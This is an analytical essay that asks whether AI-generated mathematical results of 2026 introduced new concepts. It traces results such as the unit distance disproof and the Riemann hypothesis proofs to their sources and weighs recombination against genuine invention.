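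The rule for planetary distances worked for Uranus but later failed for Neptune, so extending to a new case isn't always enough. Newton's gravity extended to different kinds of things, including tides, comets and falling apples, which is much less likely to happen by luck. The force that Liu and colleagues found in their orbit network has not been tested this way, because every orbit went round the same sun.

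People can easily learn a concept that is false. Dozens of scientists came to believe they could see Blondlot's N-rays, which don't exist. A teaching test therefore needs problems whose answers don't depend on believing in the concept. Failure to teach people a concept isn't decisive either, because a machine might have a useful concept that is too complicated for them. In that case, the test should be whether other machines can learn it.

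Gravity meets all five criteria. DreamCoder's inverse-square definition was new to the program, but not to physicists. AlphaZero's concepts come closest among the machine examples, because they helped other players with new puzzles. It is unclear how far those concepts extend, or whether they are more than combinations of known ideas. Othello-GPT's internal board meets fewer criteria, since people already had the board.

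### Does the machine have to know what it has found?

Lenat counted a concept as discovered by his program AM only if AM had both defined it and decided that it was worth investigating. Hassabis goes further and says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. In early 2026 he judged that AI systems did not yet have that kind of creativity.

Requiring that someone recognise a new abstraction before it counts as one is too strict. In 1900, Max Planck introduced packets of energy to explain the glow of hot objects, and at first he regarded them largely as a mathematical device. Einstein took them much more seriously in 1905. The concept was new before anyone understood its importance, and by the same standard a concept in a network could be new before anyone, including the machine, notices it.

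The condition makes more sense as a test of whether a machine deserves credit for a discovery. Duede notes that philosophers generally don't count pure luck or brute force as creative. If a system produced a million ideas at random and people found one good one, those people would have done most of the work. AlphaZero did use its concepts to choose moves, but Schut and colleagues had to find those concepts among the candidates and decide which were worth teaching.

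It would also be unfair to demand that a machine judge its ideas by standards it invented from nothing. DreamCoder scored its definitions by a rule its designers wrote, and AM rated its concepts by Lenat's rules of thumb, but scientists also learn from their teachers what makes a theory good. A practical test would have the machine choose its best ideas before anyone reacted to them. Suppose it proposed 1,000 concepts, of which ten later proved useful. Ten chosen at random would include a useful one only about a tenth of the time. If the machine's ten included five useful ones, that would be strong evidence that it could recognise a good idea. But as Lenat wrote, people can judge whether a concept was worthwhile only in hindsight, so in a science like physics such a test might take decades.

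## Did the mathematical proofs of 2026 need new ideas?

Testing a model on famous open problems makes it less likely that the model is recalling an existing answer, in mathematics as in other sciences. In mathematics, a computer can also check the proof, so nobody has to wait decades to learn whether the answer is right. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step is written as code, and a small program checks that it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

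Neither safeguard shows whether a proof needed a new idea, because a proof made entirely of textbook methods can pass the check just as well as one that rests on a new concept. To tell them apart, someone has to trace each part of the proof to its source and see which parts have none. Mathematicians did this in detail for a disproof that OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026.

### Counting points that are one unit apart

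The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, Erdős took a square grid and picked a distance that occurs in it very often. The grid point (1, 2) is √5 from the origin, because 1² + 2² = 5, and so are seven others, such as (2, −1). Some distances do better:

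| Squared distance | Prime factors | Grid points at that distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

If you shrink a large grid until √1,105 becomes 1, every point far from the edge has 32 neighbours at unit distance. Larger grids leave room for more primes, so the number of neighbours grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of unit distances stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

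The proof starts from the reason the numbers in the table double. The grid point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one of these factors of 5 by one of these factors of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65. Each extra prime that splits this way adds a choice between two factors, so the numbers double.

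The model enlarged the number system instead of adding primes, as Erdős did. The numbers a + bi form one of many systems called number fields, and other fields also contain roots such as √5 or √13. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members, so the numbers a + bi have degree two. In a suitable field of degree 1,000, a single prime splits into 500 pairs of factors, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose one factor from each pair.

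In most fields, two problems cancel this gain. Many combinations of factors don't correspond to any actual number in the field, and the useful points may lie too far apart. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published a theorem that yields infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, in which both problems stay small as the degree grows. The model used such a tower, then projected the resulting high-dimensional grid onto a plane while preserving the unit distances.

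*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) works out one example with an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. But the conjecture concerns n growing without limit, so even an excess this small refutes it.

### The step nobody had taken

Alon and eight other mathematicians traced most of the model's proof to existing work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to find useful numbers in a field. Coding theorists had long used class field towers to construct codes, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than the proof needed. The new part was letting the degree of the field grow.

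Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed it because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field you choose, so nothing suggests that the field matters, let alone that you should try an infinite sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this a "very scary dynamic" because the calculations are hard to control and often lead nowhere.

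Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would also have found the counterexample if they had been asked to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's proof. She may be right, but nobody can test this now. Even if she is, the model did the harder part of a synthesis, which is finding what to combine. In the experiments on joining facts, the question specified which facts to join. Erdős's question mentions only points and distances, and the model had to connect it to class field towers without being told to.

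Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. In his view, the model introduced some new, small abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. He adds that it was still integrating ideas from the mathematical literature, and that this differs from Einstein's kind of breakthrough.

The best candidate for such an abstraction is the general recipe, which covers Erdős's grid as its simplest case and the new sets of points as others. The model produced a complete and correct proof without help, but the recipe's final form is partly the work of Alon and colleagues, who generalised and simplified that proof. Sawin, for example, noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many.

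Arul Shankar goes further than Mullainathan and considers current models "capable of having original ingenious ideas". The model's written reasoning is some evidence for this. The model spent most of its effort trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, and its reasoning included the suggestion that fields of enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". It tried many ideas quickly, and became methodical once it reached the one that worked.

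### How big a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and also one of the nine, suggests a way to measure how much invention a proof requires. Imagine giving experts the shortest hint that would let them reconstruct it. If the hint is k bits long and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because experts without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints in turn. A ten-bit hint would take about a thousand attempts to find and a forty-bit hint about a trillion.

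Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short. An expert might need to be told to look for a counterexample, then nudged to generalise Erdős's grid, then given Sawin's suggestion of trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the hints would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem, about the minimum number of different distances between n points, because their proof combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He says that he is speculating.

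His measure treats novelty as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes or no. It also explains why he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, when he had first thought it was proved. A proof would probably have required a major new idea, whereas a counterexample can turn up after many attempts.

The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, was disproved in much the same way. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with AI. It disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that it was short enough for others to verify easily. A counterexample like this doesn't necessarily explain why the conjecture is false.

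Gowers expected AI to get past this limit. In May he bet that it would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### Old ideas and the prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, but the true number is 78,498. The size of such errors depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where the real part is exactly ½.

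If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never much larger than √x. If some zeros of the zeta function had real parts as high as 0.9, the error could reach about x^0.9. For x = 10¹², that would be about 60 billion instead of about a million.

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous proven bound was 41.6%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model first explored 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself. According to Anthropic, the result was a by-product of asking the model to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding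 the work.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. One of the paper's main tools, though, is Sylvester's law of inertia, a theorem about matrices from 1852. When mathematicians praise a new idea, they often mean a new use for an old tool, which is a less demanding standard than a new concept.

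On October 6, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros' real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed none and instead relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

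Dunn and Radziwiłł are unusually good judges of where the ideas came from, because the proof relies partly on techniques they pioneered. Their verdict makes this the best-documented synthesis of the year. It also raises a problem for anyone who wants to test models on questions that require a new concept, because the experts wrongly thought this was such a question.

### Stepanov's trick without polynomials

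On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof has been verified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking language and its mathematics library.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove some cases of a similar statement about curves. Stepanov's method relies on a simple fact about polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a zero of multiplicity m as m zeros. To show that a set of points is small, you build a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every one of them:

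number of points ≤ d / m

If the degree is 1,000 and every point is a zero of multiplicity 10, there are at most 100 points. A higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound.

The difficulty is that whole numbers have nothing like multiplicity, and you can't differentiate them as you would a polynomial to detect a multiple zero. Alpöge and Claude instead chained together many theta lifts, a standard device for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift took the place of one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for a sum up to a million.

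Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both old, but using a chain of lifts as a substitute for multiplicity looks like a candidate for a new abstraction, because it extends multiplicity to a setting where the usual definition makes no sense. Alpöge and Claude share the credit. Alpöge had led them to a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas, one of them already new, could be combined. Then, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

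Nobody can yet say how much of the proof is new in this sense, because other mathematicians are only beginning to understand it. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one said that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The original proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Michael Rubinstein, who ran independent checks, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

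A proof that shrinks by a factor of more than 200 in five days must have contained a lot of unnecessary material. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk by Thorne, a number theorist, that hundreds of mathematicians attended in Cambridge on December 1. They already knew that the proof was correct and had come to find out how it works.

### Waves and networks

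OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, published on October 26, is as important in its own field. A circular ripple travelling inwards piles up at the centre for only an instant. The 1991 conjecture gives how much smaller such peaks must be when averaged over a stretch of time than at the worst moment.

The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A region in which a needle can point in every direction can be extremely small, and the conjecture limits how small. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

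Such large consequences are poor evidence that the proof used a new concept, because mathematicians had long known that local smoothing would imply the Kakeya conjecture. Any proof of local smoothing would have had the same consequences, whatever its method. The human contribution is also hard to assess, because OpenAI lists only itself as the author. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that the quasi-Riemann paper, which also names no individual authors, was the work of everyone at the company.

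Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song are much more specific about who did what. In November they posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose that roads between four towns would cost 1 (A–B), 2 (B–C), 3 (A–C) and 4 (C–D). You go through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that would close a loop, so you build the roads costing 1, 2 and 4.

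The time it takes to sort a list of roads by price grows faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had wondered for decades whether a program that makes no random choices could always finish in time proportional to the number of roads. The new algorithm shows that one can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month that, according to its three authors, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work.

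Their statement is better evidence of who had the ideas than of how new the ideas are, since a model can supply every idea in a proof even if each has a precedent. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any possible, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. The new result implies that their algorithm had been running in linear time all along. The field therefore already had a fast enough algorithm but lacked the argument showing this, which Astra supplied.

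### Records from a twenty-year-old method

In the records for elliptic curves, a model made progress mostly by applying a known method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at another fractional solution, with x = 129/100, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number, and this curve has rank 1.

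Elliptic curves of high rank are extremely rare. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that the last human advance before Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 took 18 years. Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. *Rank ≥ 32* credits the current record, a curve of rank at least 32, to Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li. Its equation has a 71-digit coefficient, and anyone can check the claim using a list of 32 independent solutions.

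Quanta Magazine reported in November that the AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*). The curves are new, and finding them took skill and a great deal of computation. But the method specified what to look for, so the records are application by the definitions used here. The unit distance problem had no such method, and the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid gave no improvement.

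### Is it all recombination?

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still say that the models are searching the literature. They know more published mathematics than any person, they are free to try approaches that probably won't work, and they find direct connections between subjects whose specialists rarely talk to each other. On this view, the models spent 2026 finding connections that people had overlooked, and progress will slow when those run out.

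"Recombination" describes the quasi-Riemann proof well and the unit distance proof fairly well, but it leaves out the difficult part of the search, which is choosing what to combine. Suppose mathematics had 10,000 standard methods and a proof needed a particular three. There would be about 170 billion possible combinations, and 650 random attempts would have about four chances in a billion of including the right one. A model that succeeds after hundreds of failures rather than billions must be good at judging which combinations are promising.

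The usual reply to the sceptic is that most human mathematics also recombines existing ideas. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points to Zeev Dvir's proof of a version of the Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two short, clever arguments that solved well-known problems. Mathematicians don't think less of either proof for using familiar tools. If a person had written the unit distance paper, Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's leading journals.

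This reply shows that recombination can be first-rate mathematics, but not that all mathematics is recombination. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois studied how an equation's solutions can change places, and used this to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. The resulting concept of a group now helps chemists classify crystals and physicists classify particles. Litt notes that many mathematicians work on long programmes of this kind rather than on single problems, and that by May AI had made little difference to his own field, which works this way.

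The unit distance proof is not in the same class as Galois's work. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory has much more to contribute to the field than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tool.

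The choice of problems could also make models look more inventive than they are. Litt observes that the most successful autonomous systems work through whole lists of open problems and solve some of them, and Wood points out that nobody sees all the incorrect proofs that models produce. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős. But the Riemann hypothesis was not chosen for its suitability to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that for decades beforehand people had named it as the result that would signal very powerful AI.

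### Who has used a model's idea since?

Other mathematicians began to build on the unit distance proof within days. Before the end of May, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved another famous conjecture and cited the commentary on the model's proof.

Adding pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different results, but multiplying them gives 42. With the first ten powers of two, adding gives 55 different results and multiplying gives 19. The sum-product conjecture is that, for any large set, the number of different sums or the number of different products must be nearly as large as the square of the set's size. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues showed that the conjecture is false for real numbers.

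Two follow-up papers, *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) in June and *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) in July, have titles that name parts of the model's construction. A Minkowski grid is the regular arrangement of points that a number field forms in high-dimensional space. Sawin (2026) returned to the original question in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, and Terence Tao published a "digestion" of the constructions.

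People have learned the approach and are using it, which was one of the criteria for a new abstraction. Its reach looks limited so far. These problems are all close relatives of the first one, and Sawin found serious obstacles when he considered extending the method to Erdős's distinct distances problem and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. Sequences of fields with growing degree were also not new, since Venkatesh had already used one to pack spheres.

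A second case of reuse involves two companies' models. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis begins on October 6 with a Stepanov-style determinant (a number calculated from a square table of numbers) that OpenAI announced that day. Alpöge and Claude reached the general form of the hypothesis on November 16. If the timeline is right, an idea from an OpenAI model's work helped Alpöge and Claude find the proof.

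An idea can be reused only if somebody notices it, and models do not always make this easy. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on the computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, describes searching an OpenAI proof for its decisive step. The proof covers the routine preparation at length, but the decisive step, a particular way of lining up quantum states, appears deep in the paper without comment. Among hundreds of papers written like this, a useful new concept could go unused because nobody has picked it out.

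### What changes when the answer needs a measurement

Mathematical knowledge is unusually easy to combine. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 theorem is still true, and if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A proof with a million steps is as certain as one with ten. Swanson's reasoning about fish oil had the same form, but the trial supported it only for some patients. If two biological links each hold in 70% of patients, independently of each other, both hold in only 49%. The longer the chain of such links, the less a synthesis from papers can be trusted without an experiment.

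Ruling out wrong ideas also takes far longer outside mathematics. Claude could discard 650 ideas about the zeta function using only some computing time, but testing 650 ideas about Raynaud's syndrome in consecutive six-week trials would take 75 years. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that some teams are building systems in which an AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. However, these systems can't make a patient's blood vessels respond faster.

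The problems also differ. Everyone already agreed on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it was a closed problem in Collins's sense, despite its difficulty. Mullainathan thinks an AI scientist will have to understand existing knowledge, real-world data and the space of mathematical objects together. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence about existing knowledge and mathematical objects, but they involve no real-world data.

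General relativity involved both kinds of work. Einstein needed a geometry of curved space, and Grossmann pointed him to one that Riemann had begun in 1854. Models found forgotten tools in distant fields this year, and one might well have found that geometry. But consistent calculations gave both 0.87 and 1.75 arcseconds for how far the Sun bends starlight, and a proof checker could not have shown which was right. Physicists had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to photograph the stars near the Sun.
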